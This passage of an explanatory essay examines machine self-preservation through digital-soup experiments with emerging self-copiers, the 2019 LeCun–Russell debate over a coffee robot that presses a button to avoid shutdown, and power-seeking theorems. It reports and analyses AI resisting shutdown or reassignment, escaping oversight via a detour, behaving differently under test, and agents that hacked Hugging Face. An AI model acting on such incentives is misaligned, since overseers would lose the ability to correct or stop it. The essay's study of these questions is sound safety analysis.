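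The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the whole soup compressed, since thousands of copies of the same program compress far better than random bytes. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. Some takeovers happened almost at once, and others only after thousands of epochs.

The researchers also tested whether the successful runs had started with a copier by luck. They made 1,000 further runs of 128 epochs, long enough for a copier present at the start to spread. Copiers took over in only three of them. A single handwritten copier placed in a random soup took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Most of the others presumably failed because a new copier is fragile. For instance, if it lands in the second half of a pair, the program in the first half may overwrite it before it runs.

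Copiers took over in about half the runs even when no bytes were randomly replaced and programs were paired in a fixed pattern. The researchers concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other, and that lucky starts and random mutation played only a small part.

In one run, the researchers tagged each of the roughly eight million starting bytes to trace where the parts of the first copier came from. The copier appeared around epoch 2,350, when a program execution joined pieces that earlier executions had moved around. It couldn't handle zero bytes, which end a loop, and these soon spread through the soup. A new family of copiers that could handle them then took over.

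Other languages gave very different results. In a version of Forth, an older programming language, a single byte can copy itself into the partner program, and copiers took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. Copiers also appeared when the researchers ran 16-byte programs on a simulated Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. The first copiers used commands that push values onto a stack, a temporary store that overlapped the partner's memory in this set-up. Later copiers, which used the Z80's built-in command for copying a whole block of memory, displaced them.

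No copiers arose from random bytes in billions of program runs in SUBLEQ or a modified version of it. SUBLEQ has only one command, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less, but it can in principle compute anything that the other languages can. The shortest copier the researchers managed to write took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in the modified version. When they placed a handwritten copier in either soup, copiers often took over quickly. If all 25 bytes of the shorter copier had to be exactly right, the chance of producing them at random would be about 1 in 10^60. The true chance is probably higher, since other programs could also copy themselves, but nobody has measured it.

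### Simpler explanations

In July 2026, a group that included two of the original researchers published a different account of how copiers arise (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026, *BFF*). The 2024 experiments could detect copiers only once they had spread, so they did not distinguish a copier's first appearance from its takeover of the soup. The new study uses a test that can recognise a single copier.

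The test joins a program to 64 random bytes and runs the pair. If the program is a copier, the random half now contains a copy. The test then joins that copy to fresh random bytes and runs it, and so on for five generations. It performs this procedure nine times and counts the bytes that come out the same in at least three of the nine runs. The researchers counted a program as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes met this standard. They allowed mismatches because copiers contain many unused bytes that a copy can work without.

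In their version of BFF, the soup produced its first copier after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction changes two programs, so this meant testing about 5 million programs. The researchers then left out the soup and drew 64 random bytes at a time. Finding a copier this way took about 29 million programs on average, roughly six times as many.

Changing the odds made random drawing much faster. Picking a command half the time and some other byte the rest of the time cut the average to 450,000 programs. Including the value 64 in the favoured group cut it to 94,000. Programs in this version can use that value to set the two markers 64 places apart, at matching positions in the two halves. Kontoyiannis's term for this is an "educated monkey", although the odds here favour the vocabulary of copiers rather than that of English.

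One objection is that a fresh random program changes all 64 bytes at once, while an interaction in the soup usually changes only one or so. The researchers also tried changing each byte with a probability of 1 in 50, 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, which is about the rate in the soup. With all byte values equally likely, this took between 200 million and 950 million programs, far more than the soup needed, partly because the soup gradually fills with useful commands. Simply switching to the best odds made mutation faster than the soup even at the lowest rate, where it took 1.9 million programs.

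Knierim and colleagues also tested the idea that copiers form by joining smaller pieces into larger ones. They cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set limit. Copiers still appeared, a little later under strict limits, but they no longer took over. On this evidence, interactions between programs are necessary for copiers to spread, but not for them to first appear.

This weakens the 2024 paper's explanation but not its main observation, that copiers arose and took over without a score or a handwritten ancestor. It also makes chance more important, because the first copier arose by luck. The luck required is modest. One success in 29 million is roughly the chance of getting 25 specific bits right in a program of 512 bits.

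### Counting every short program

The soup experiments estimate how common copiers are by sampling. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017), C G, LaBar and colleagues instead ran every possible eight-command program in Avida, where programs are strings of commands from a list of 26. They checked whether each of the roughly 209 billion programs produced offspring.

Exactly 914 of them could copy themselves, or about 1 in 228 million. None of the eight billion programs with seven commands could, and earlier searches had found none with five or six. All 914 contain the three commands that copying in Avida requires, which reserve memory for the offspring, copy a command into it and split it off. Nearly three quarters of the copiers belong to four large families. Within each family, any program can be turned into any other one change at a time, without losing the ability to copy at any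 step.

In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) explain that researchers had always started Avida with a handwritten copier because they thought copiers were too rare to find at random. They add that the number of copiers depends on the list of commands, which had changed since the system began in 1993.

The standard handwritten copier has 15 commands. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, calculated that if it were the only copier of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. They then tested a billion random 15-command programs and found 58 different copiers, about a hundred trillion times as many as expected if only one existed.

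The gap exists because most of a copier's commands can be anything, just as 980 bits of the 1,000-bit program made no difference. Adami and LaBar estimate that only about five commands' worth of a 15-command program had to be right. Copiers were somewhat more common among 30-command programs, at 106 in a billion, because the necessary commands had more places to appear.

They also tried what they call a biased typewriter. They counted how often each command appeared in the 58 copiers, generated another billion programs with those frequencies, and found 14,495 copiers, 250 times as many. But the bias has to be the right one, because a typewriter that never produced the command for splitting off the offspring would never produce a copier.

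The table converts these results into the number of bits that would have to be exactly right to give the same odds.

| Random programs | One copier in about | Equivalent in exact bits |
|---|---|---|
| Avida, 8 commands, all equally likely | 228 million | 28 |
| Avida, 15 commands, all equally likely | 17 million | 24 |
| Avida, 15 commands, biased typewriter | 69,000 | 16 |
| BFF, 64 bytes, all equally likely | 29 million | 25 |
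| BFF, 64 bytes, best odds tried | 94,000 | 17 |

The figures are surprisingly similar for two systems with such different commands, but they shouldn't be assumed to apply generally. Both languages have a copy command, and both systems give a program space for its offspring. The figure must be much higher in SUBLEQ, and it is much lower in the Forth soup, where one byte can be enough.

### Copying and problem-solving together

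A program that only copies itself is far from a useful machine. In the other paper of July 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also gave random programs a task. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the simulated Z80 among 32 grids and gave each grid a polynomial to calculate, such as a formula with a square or a cube in it. The Z80 has no command for multiplication, so a program has to multiply by repeated addition.

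Before a program can interact with another, the computer tests it on three numbers. A program that gets all three right is certain or nearly certain to be selected for an interaction, since the computer deducts a little for long calculations. A program that fails has a 30% chance of being selected. Unlike in the 2024 experiment, the researchers reward correct answers. They do not reward copying, and the computer never does the copying for a program. A copier will eventually overwrite a program that solves its polynomial but cannot copy itself.

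Over a million epochs, programs emerged that could both copy themselves and solve polynomials. The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes for a chain of commands that each copied two bytes, and as they spread, the number of solved polynomials fell. Later copiers used the Z80's block-copying command, which takes only a few bytes and leaves the rest free for arithmetic. As these took over, the number of solved polynomials rose again.

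The compact copiers would have taken over even without a reward for solving polynomials, because they withstand random changes better, but the reward sped this up. When the researchers removed the block-copying command and its closest relatives from the language, programs arose that copied one byte at a time in a loop. These took over reliably only with the reward. Without it, they had not fully replaced the older copiers after ten million epochs.

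Some programs also came to behave differently in the test than in an interaction. During the test, the computer puts the input number in a particular storage slot, which is set to zero at all other times. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that checked this slot and stopped early if it held anything but zero, which reduced their deduction for long calculations. Nobody had rewarded programs for telling the two situations apart, but the slot happened to let them do so, and the deduction favored those that did.

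Programs needed partial solutions from easier polynomials to solve the harder ones. In most runs, 5% of interactions paired a program with a partner from anywhere in the population, so partial solutions could move between grids. Programs on completely isolated grids solved only the simplest formulas. Cicala and colleagues also found that programs solved more of the hard polynomials when the computer did the copying, because they could then use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. An engineer who wanted capable programs would therefore have little reason to use emergent copying, since it is not the most efficient way to get them.

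### What a copier does and doesn't have

Copiers persist in the soup, but nothing in them represents survival. The BFF loop moves two markers and copies a byte, and it would copy a useless or harmful sequence in the same way. It cannot detect a threat, so a soup full of copiers behaves the same whether the researchers are about to end the simulation or plan to run it for another year. A copier is self-preserving only in the sense that its byte sequence is likely to remain in the soup, because it keeps being written into new places. The particular 64 bytes that hold it now may be overwritten in the next epoch. The copier also has no drive in the sense used here, because something with a drive would use different means in different situations, and the loop has only one.

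The soup matters more for what happens after the first copier appears. Copies differ through mutation or faulty copying, and some variants spread better than others, which is enough for natural selection to begin. In Avida, C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 copiers into one population to compete, and repeated this 200 times. In about 65% of the populations, the most common program descended from one of the same three copiers, all of which were among the fastest at reproducing. On the simulated Z80, selection replaced fragile copiers with more robust ones.

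A population of programs can therefore start with no evolutionary history and acquire one within a few thousand epochs. On Millikan's account of function, the first copier's parts have no function because they came together by accident, like Swampman's. Its distant descendants have a copying loop because their ancestors' loops made copies, so their loop has the function of copying.

The absence of an evolutionary past is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because under the right conditions a population that has never evolved can start to, without anybody deciding that it should. This doesn't refute Boudry, who makes an exception for machines that people allow to evolve through blind natural selection. But his exception suggests that someone has to set up the evolution, and in the BFF soup nobody wrote a copier or a rule for choosing between programs.

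Although the self-copying programs arose by chance, people set up nearly everything else. They chose a language with a copying command, let programs write into each other's memory and ran them billions of times. On an ordinary computer, the operating system normally prevents one program from writing into another's memory. A faulty spreadsheet program usually crashes rather than overwriting the web browser with copies of itself. The experiments show that copying can arise easily by chance in an environment that allows it, but the SUBLEQ results show that even a permissive environment may not be enough.

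### Systems that do not copy themselves

A language model in ordinary use does not go through anything like the soup. Its weights stay the same while it answers questions, and it does not write them over the weights of other models. Engineers decide which models to copy and which to delete. Their choices may be another kind of selection, but it would not begin with a program that happened to copy itself.

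The measured odds don't carry over to such a system either, because they apply to short random programs, and a trained model isn't random. They are also the odds of copying, a much narrower task than avoiding shutdown. A copier in BFF only needs a partner to overwrite, while a machine that resists being switched off has to deal with the particular switch, operator or command that would stop it. Nobody has counted how many random programs do that, and the count would depend on the kind of shutdown the researchers chose.

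One program that copies itself can become many thousands in the soup, but an accidental quirk in a machine that is never copied doesn't spread, even if it is just as likely to arise. Suppose each machine had an independent one-in-29-million chance of having a quirk that made it harder to switch off. If a manufacturer built a billion machines, about 34 would have the quirk. A year later there would still be about 34, minus any that had broken down, provided the machines didn't copy themselves and nobody copied them.

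Chance is therefore a poor explanation for widespread self-preserving behaviour among machines that do not copy themselves. If many such machines avoided being switched off, the cause would more likely be something they had in common, such as their training or the tasks they were performing.

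## A robot that must stay on to fetch coffee

People give jobs to very different kinds of machines, and a machine that is switched off can't finish its job. In September 2019, several well-known AI researchers argued in public about whether this alone could make a machine resist being switched off. The argument began when LeCun posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his article with Zador.

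The Scientific American article opens with HAL and with Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Zador and LeCun think these stories seem plausible because intelligence and the drive to survive, though separate, were joined in our own ancestry. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from elsewhere, and in animals it came from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence then became a way to gain rank and leave more offspring. AI systems did not evolve, so in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and the intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

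The article supports this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance, although males of both species fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the pursuit of dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. These examples are decent evidence that an intelligent animal need not seek dominance, but no evidence that it need not want to live, since an orangutan with no interest in rank will still flee from a tiger.

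### Russell's robot and its ancestors

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange under LeCun's post. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that the researchers who worry about AI do not base their case on instincts. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because that would stop it from making money.

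Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then put the objection in mathematical form using a toy Markov decision process. It consists of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the rewards. Solving it means finding the actions with the highest expected total reward. In Russell's example, the only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is "some probability, however small" that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. According to Russell, the optimal solution must include pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

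The argument was more than ten years old by then. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". A drive in this sense need not be a stable disposition. His example, in the talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a chess robot. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own standard. He expected it to resist, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he imagined a roboticist who reassures nervous visitors that he can always unplug the machine, though nothing in a simple chess objective counts against killing him.

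Omohundro also argued that advanced systems would act like maximisers. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting energy without ending up better off, and others can exploit it. A system that can modify itself has reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem from economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

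However, the theorem allows the utility function to assign value to almost anything. A robot that gives great weight to letting people switch it off can be just as consistent as one that gives it none. Omohundro must therefore also assume that the robot's goal includes nothing about shutdown, which is why his claim contains the word "unless".

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals, because the same few things help achieve nearly all final goals. Staying in operation is the usual example. LeCun and Zador's article in effect defends something close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom accepts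 that intelligence supplies no goal, but he also asks what happens once a machine has been given one, which their article doesn't discuss.

### What the button is worth

Russell gave no figures, but a small example is easy to work through. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 1 and takes 10 steps to fetch. Each step of delay reduces its value by 1%, so the robot multiplies by a discount of 0.99 for every step. Each step also carries a 1% risk that somebody switches the robot off, in which case it earns nothing. If it goes straight for the coffee, the expected value is

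(0.99 × 0.99)^10 = 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Now add a button that ends the risk for good. Pressing it takes one extra step, during which the risk still applies. After that, only the 10 ordinary steps of delay remain:

(0.99 × 0.99) × 0.99^10 = 0.99^12 ≈ 0.89

The robot therefore presses the button, even if doing so switches off a human, as in Russell's version. It gains only seven hundredths of a cup of coffee, but nothing in its objective counts against switching off the person.

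The designers can easily cancel a gain this small. If they deduct more than about 0.07 for pressing the button, the robot won't press it. The robot also won't press it if the risk is low enough. At a risk of 0.05% a step, going straight for the coffee is worth about 0.900 and pressing first is worth about 0.895, because the delay reduces the value more than the risk does.

For an errand of T steps with a risk of q at each, pressing the button is worthwhile only if (1 − q)^(T−1) is smaller than the discount. With 10 steps and a discount of 0.99, the break-even risk is about 0.11% a step. Russell's "however small" is therefore correct if pressing has no downside for the robot, for instance because the button works instantly or because delay doesn't matter. Any downside creates a threshold below which the robot ignores the risk. The threshold falls as the errand gets longer, to about 0.01% a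 step for 100 steps.

The table gives some variations. In the last two rows, the robot has a standing order, so it starts on a new cup, also worth 1, as soon as it delivers the previous one.

| Situation | Value if it leaves the button | Value if it presses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 1% risk | 0.818 | 0.886 | Press |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.1 for pressing | 0.818 | 0.786 | Leave |
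| 10 steps, 0.05% risk | 0.900 | 0.895 | Leave |
| 100 steps, 0.05% risk | 0.348 | 0.362 | Press |
| 10 steps, 1% risk, but a second robot takes over at once | 0.904 | 0.895 | Leave |
| Standing order, 1% risk | 4.49 | 9.27 | Press |
| Standing order, 0.05% risk | 8.99 | 9.36 | Press |

When the robot has a standing order instead of a single errand, it presses even at a risk of 0.05%, and the penalty needed to stop it at a risk of 1% rises from about 0.07 to about 4.8. A designer who tested the penalty only on single errands would wrongly conclude that it was large enough.

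### LeCun's replies

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who had recently shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond to Russell. LeCun replied with five numbered points.

He first wrote that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, so anyone can then turn it off. This is true if the robot is asked for a single cup, but a robot with a standing order always has another cup to fetch, so it still has a reason to stay on.

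He also argued that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. The penalty for pressing the button is one such term, and it works if it is large enough and covers the right actions.

Third, he wrote that designers would need some way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, much as education and laws reshape what people aim for. The robot may have a reason to prevent that too. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk that somebody will reassign the robot to make tea. Reassignment is as bad as shutdown under the robot's present objective, since no coffee arrives either way, so a button that prevents reassignment is worth as much as one that prevents shutdown. Omohundro had argued on the same grounds that systems would protect their goals from change, apart from a few unusual cases.

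LeCun's last two points were about whether a rogue machine could be defeated. He wrote that even the most intelligent machine is limited by physics and vulnerable to attack, as people are to viruses. He also argued that a second machine built solely to neutralise the rogue one would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. It is doubtful that they always do, and neither point bears on whether the robot would have a reason to resist being switched off.

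Zador argued that there might be no such reason, because the robot could be defeated. Humans might retaliate or build protector robots, so attacking them could be a bad way to get coffee. The example partly supports him, since the robot would do better not to press the button if pressing it had more than about an 8% chance of getting the robot switched off on the spot. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

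LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build super-intelligent machines were foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote, but nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. His objection had shifted from what Russell's robot would do to whether anyone would build it.

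Russell thought that engineers were already building machines of this kind, because the standard method in AI was to optimise a fixed objective and assume it was the right one. He gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook, where he was chief AI scientist, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions, while LeCun saw an unremarkable case of a company noticing a side effect and fixing it. Both descriptions are fair, but software that ranks posts cannot stop its engineers from editing it, so Facebook's experience is weak evidence about whether people could correct a machine that can foresee and prevent the correction.

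Another participant, Richard Mallah, doubted that designers could list every caveat an objective needs. In the coffee example, they might penalise pressing the button but forget to penalise a detour through a back corridor, which adds one step and keeps the robot out of everyone's reach. The detour is worth 0.89, the same as pressing the button was before the penalty.

Bengio said the disagreement was about whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they write and the values they hold. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity's existence was at stake. He also worried that somebody might release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed, even if safe designs existed.

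Much of the confusion in the exchange arises because the participants never specified a probability distribution over objectives. Russell had shown that pressing the button is optimal in at least one decision problem. Zador replied that scenarios in which killing humans is optimal are probably vanishingly rare. Both claims can be true. To settle how worried to be, the participants would have had to choose an environment, assign a probability to each possible objective, and calculate how likely it is that avoiding shutdown is the best policy. Even then, they would not know how often training produces systems that follow the best policy.

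### Neither luck nor instinct

The robot's behaviour is due to chance only in the sense that nobody intended it. If a million identical robots solved the coffee problem correctly, all of them would press the button. In the soup experiments, by contrast, one random program in about 29 million could copy itself.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes self-preserving behaviour like the robot's to the combination of a goal, an environment and the available actions, and finds nothing in current evidence comparable to an animal's survival drive. He concludes that if the behaviour comes from the incentives, engineers have to change them, for example by making an agent's objective indifferent to interruption.

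This result requires a robot that models its own shutdown as a possible event, can act to make shutdown less likely, and chooses actions by their expected results. Omohundro's chess robot meets all three conditions. An ordinary chess program also chooses moves by their expected results, but its model contains only the board, so none of the moves it considers affects its power supply.

Later in the exchange, LeCun pointed out that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous in the relevant way. Engineers trained systems to optimise an objective, and the finished systems then carried out their task without referring to that objective. A robot that had learned a fixed route to the coffee machine would follow the route and ignore the button. This reply was strong at the time, but it is weaker now that language models work as agents and choose their own steps towards a user's goal. Experiments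 are needed to show how closely these agents resemble the coffee robot.

An animal such as a fox flees from dogs whether or not it has anything else to do, but even a robot that protects itself has no reason to avoid shutdown once it has delivered its only cup. If a second robot would pick up the tray and carry on without delay, switching off the first would not affect the delivery, and pressing the button would only waste a step. If the robot had to restart to load a map of the kitchen, it would switch itself off. Similarly, once Omohundro's chess robot had a copy running on another machine, it would lose little if the original were destroyed.

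Self-preservation of this kind is an instrumental goal, and on a single errand it is hardly a drive. A standing order to fetch coffee makes it more like one, because the robot then has a reason to protect itself every day, in many different situations. People might find it hard to tell such a robot from one that valued its own survival until they offered to replace it with a better coffee fetcher, which would give only the robot that valued its survival a reason to resist.

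### The dispute in 2026

Boudry argues against instrumental convergence in his March 2026 essay on HAL, which also appeared in Human Progress as *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. He thinks the argument for it exploits an ambiguity in the word "goal". A chess program's goal, unlike an animal's, is confined to one game or even one move. A chess engine can't checkmate anyone when it is unplugged, yet none resists being rebooted just before it delivers mate. He is right that chess engines don't resist, but the reason is that they have no representation of the plug.

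Boudry recommends that designers make goals conditional and time-bounded, so that a system pursues them "only while you are running" and always subject to further instructions. The coffee example suggests that this wording is not enough. The robot in that example already gets no reward after it is switched off, which is why it presses the button. To remove the incentive, its designers would have to design the objective so that the robot loses no reward by being switched off.

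He also proposes an explicit rule that "any such resistance will set your reward function to zero". This is the most severe form of LeCun's safeguard term. Under it, touching the button is worth 0, compared with 0.82 for leaving it alone. The designers still have to decide whether taking the back corridor counts as resistance.

Boudry denies that a robust drive for self-preservation follows inevitably from high intelligence or from complex, long-term objectives. The calculation supports his claim about intelligence. It also shows that the drive is not inevitable, since a penalty or a replacement robot reverses the result. But longer errands strengthen the incentive to stay on when other things are equal.

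Tests in which language models received shutdown instructions provide more evidence for Boudry's side. In a discussion on the Human Progress newsletter, a defender of his view writes that models which resist in one setup comply perfectly in another, depending on wording and framing, and that this looks unlike anything instrumental convergence predicts. Variation alone doesn't count against the theory, because the coffee robot also presses in some situations and not in others. But the robot's behaviour depends on the size of the risk and how much it must give up to avoid it, so a change of wording that left both the same would make no difference.

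Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, defends a strong version of the thesis. In a statement to Quanta Magazine, published in April 2026, he said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it "needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". He said it will derive the goal of surviving even if nobody ever gives it that goal.

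When Quanta put this to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, she also used the example of coffee. A person asked to fetch a cup doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop her, so in Mitchell's view the argument wrongly assumes that intelligence works by single-minded calculation. This is a good objection to the more extravagant predictions, but it is less effective against modest self-protection, since the same person will look both ways before she crosses the road to the café. She also has many other goals, which act as penalties on doing anything terrible to get the coffee. Hinton's statement leaves out such penalties and the other disadvantages of acting, so it is stronger than the calculation supports. An agent can work out that it must survive to finish a task and still have no reason to resist a shutdown.

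LeCun has not changed his mind. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wants AI systems that are safe by design and do not depend on later fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the task to making aircraft safe. An essay, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that his proposed architecture contains built-in motivations, some of which work directly against human control. If that is right, engineers following his design would build in some of the drives that he and Zador said machines lacked.

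In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents did not worry him either. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed the badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. His diagnosis may well be correct, and the incident did not involve resisting shutdown. But Russell's robot also does exactly what people asked it to do, so an agent's obedience to its assigned goal does not answer Russell's argument.

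Bengio, who tried to mediate in 2019, has moved much closer to Russell's position. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes a note in which he writes that a form of self-preservation goal may explain some AI behaviour. "Nobody gives the system that survival goal," he writes, but staying in operation helps it achieve almost any other goal. He adds that imitation may reinforce the survival goal, since self-preservation is a pervasive theme in the human writing that models learn from.

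Bengio's remedy is to build systems that have no goals to protect. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without acting in it, and that could monitor and restrain AI agents. By January 2026, his research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin", he told Fortune (Goldman, 2026).

Hinton speaks of "any" sufficiently intelligent agent and Bengio of "almost any" goal. Both are claims about how common the incentive to stay on is among all the goals a machine might have, so the example of a robot with one goal can't settle them. Testing them would require a way to choose goals at random and count how many give a machine a reason to stay on.

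## Agents with randomly chosen desires

One way to test Hinton's and Bengio's claims is to imagine a rational agent whose desires are chosen at random, like the monkey's keystrokes. Its actions would not be random, because it would always do whatever best served those desires.

People usually take the idea of randomly chosen desires seriously because of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can be combined almost freely. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow illustrates the thesis with a superintelligent machine that wants nothing more than to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pictured a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle in one corner, to argue that people shouldn't assume an unfamiliar mind wants what they want.

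The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how probable they are. Treating a machine's desires as randomly chosen requires the further assumption that, if nobody has designed them, we should consider them a random sample from all possible desires. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks it fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

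### The simplest count

Suppose a machine can either accept shutdown or stay on and bring about whichever of n outcomes it likes best. Shutdown is one more outcome, so there are n + 1 in all. Now draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, such as a number between 0 and 1 with every number equally likely. Ties have probability zero, so exactly one outcome has the highest value, and each is as likely as any other to be the one. Shutdown is therefore best with probability

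1/(n + 1)

If a machine's desires are chosen at random, the chance that it prefers shutdown to every other outcome is 25% when there are three others and 1% when there are 99. The machine is equally likely to prefer shutdown or any single alternative, but it has a reason to avoid shutdown if it prefers even one of the alternatives.

The count assumes that staying on has no downside. Suppose the machine has to outwit its operators to stay on, and this reduces the value of staying on by 0.3, on the same scale from 0 to 1. With three outcomes, staying on is then worthwhile in about 45% of draws instead of 75%. With 99 outcomes, the figure falls from 99% to 69%. More outcomes can't push it above 70%, because in 30% of draws shutdown is worth more than 0.7, and no other outcome can then be worth 0.3 more than shutdown.

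Gallow makes the same point about his own life. A billion dollars might help him pursue his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take.

### Two rooms and an off switch

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem based on this kind of count. They cite LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the view that people worry about power-seeking machines because they attribute human traits to machines. They wanted to show instead that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment.

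Their main example is a small Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell used for the coffee robot. From its starting point, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. It can't reverse this choice, so if it shuts down, it stays shut down. Each room has an entrance and two spots beyond it. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot forever. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step.

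That makes eight states, and a reward function gives each of them a number. Turner and colleagues permute these numbers, assigning the same numbers to the states in a different order. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives an example in which shutdown is worth 3, each spot on the left 2, each spot on the right 1, and the other three states 0. An agent with these rewards shuts down. If shutdown swaps rewards with a spot on the right, the agent goes to that spot instead and collects the 3.

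These eight numbers have 1,680 different arrangements. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them and ties for best in 149. In the other 1,210, the agent does better by staying on.

In the theorem, one choice beats another for "most" reward functions if, whatever numbers we start with, at least as many arrangements of those numbers favour the first choice as favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the arrangements.

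Shutdown can't be the best choice in more arrangements of rewards than staying on. In any arrangement where shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of a place where the agent could remain makes staying on better. Different arrangements always give different results after the swap, so staying on is best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown. With a third place to remain, staying on is also best in some arrangements that the swap doesn't pair with one where shutdown is best.

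If we draw the eight rewards independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely, the same agent goes right in about 47% of draws, goes left in 29% and shuts down in 24%. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare only the three states it could reach next, and it would shut down a third of the time. Looking further ahead makes the agent less likely to shut down here because the rooms offer a choice later on.

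The video game Pac-Man has many more states. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that it can't leave, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most ways of scoring the game therefore favour not dying immediately, even though most have nothing to do with the usual score.

The proof also applies to states other than death. For example, an agent tends not to settle at any one spot in a room, since there are other spots it might prefer. It may still pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, but it can't go anywhere after shutdown.

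Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent can do from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average value of a single draw. An agent at a spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. An action that leads to more power is usually more likely to be optimal, but not always. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

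The theorem covers finite environments and agents that act optimally in them. It also counts every arrangement equally, although Turner and colleagues point out that some may be much more likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow studies a superintelligent agent he calls Sia. Her desires assign a number to every complete way the world could turn out, which he calls a world for short. He draws these numbers at random, subject to three conditions:

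- Every world has the same expected value.
- Each world's value is as likely to be a certain amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- The values are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

Under these conditions, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse in any one-off decision, because every possible set of desires has an equally likely mirror image. In the mirror image, each value is the same distance from the average but on the opposite side, which reverses her preference. If the choice is between living and dying, she is equally likely to choose either.

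When Sia has n acts to choose from, the probability that she chooses any particular one is at least

1/2^(n−1)

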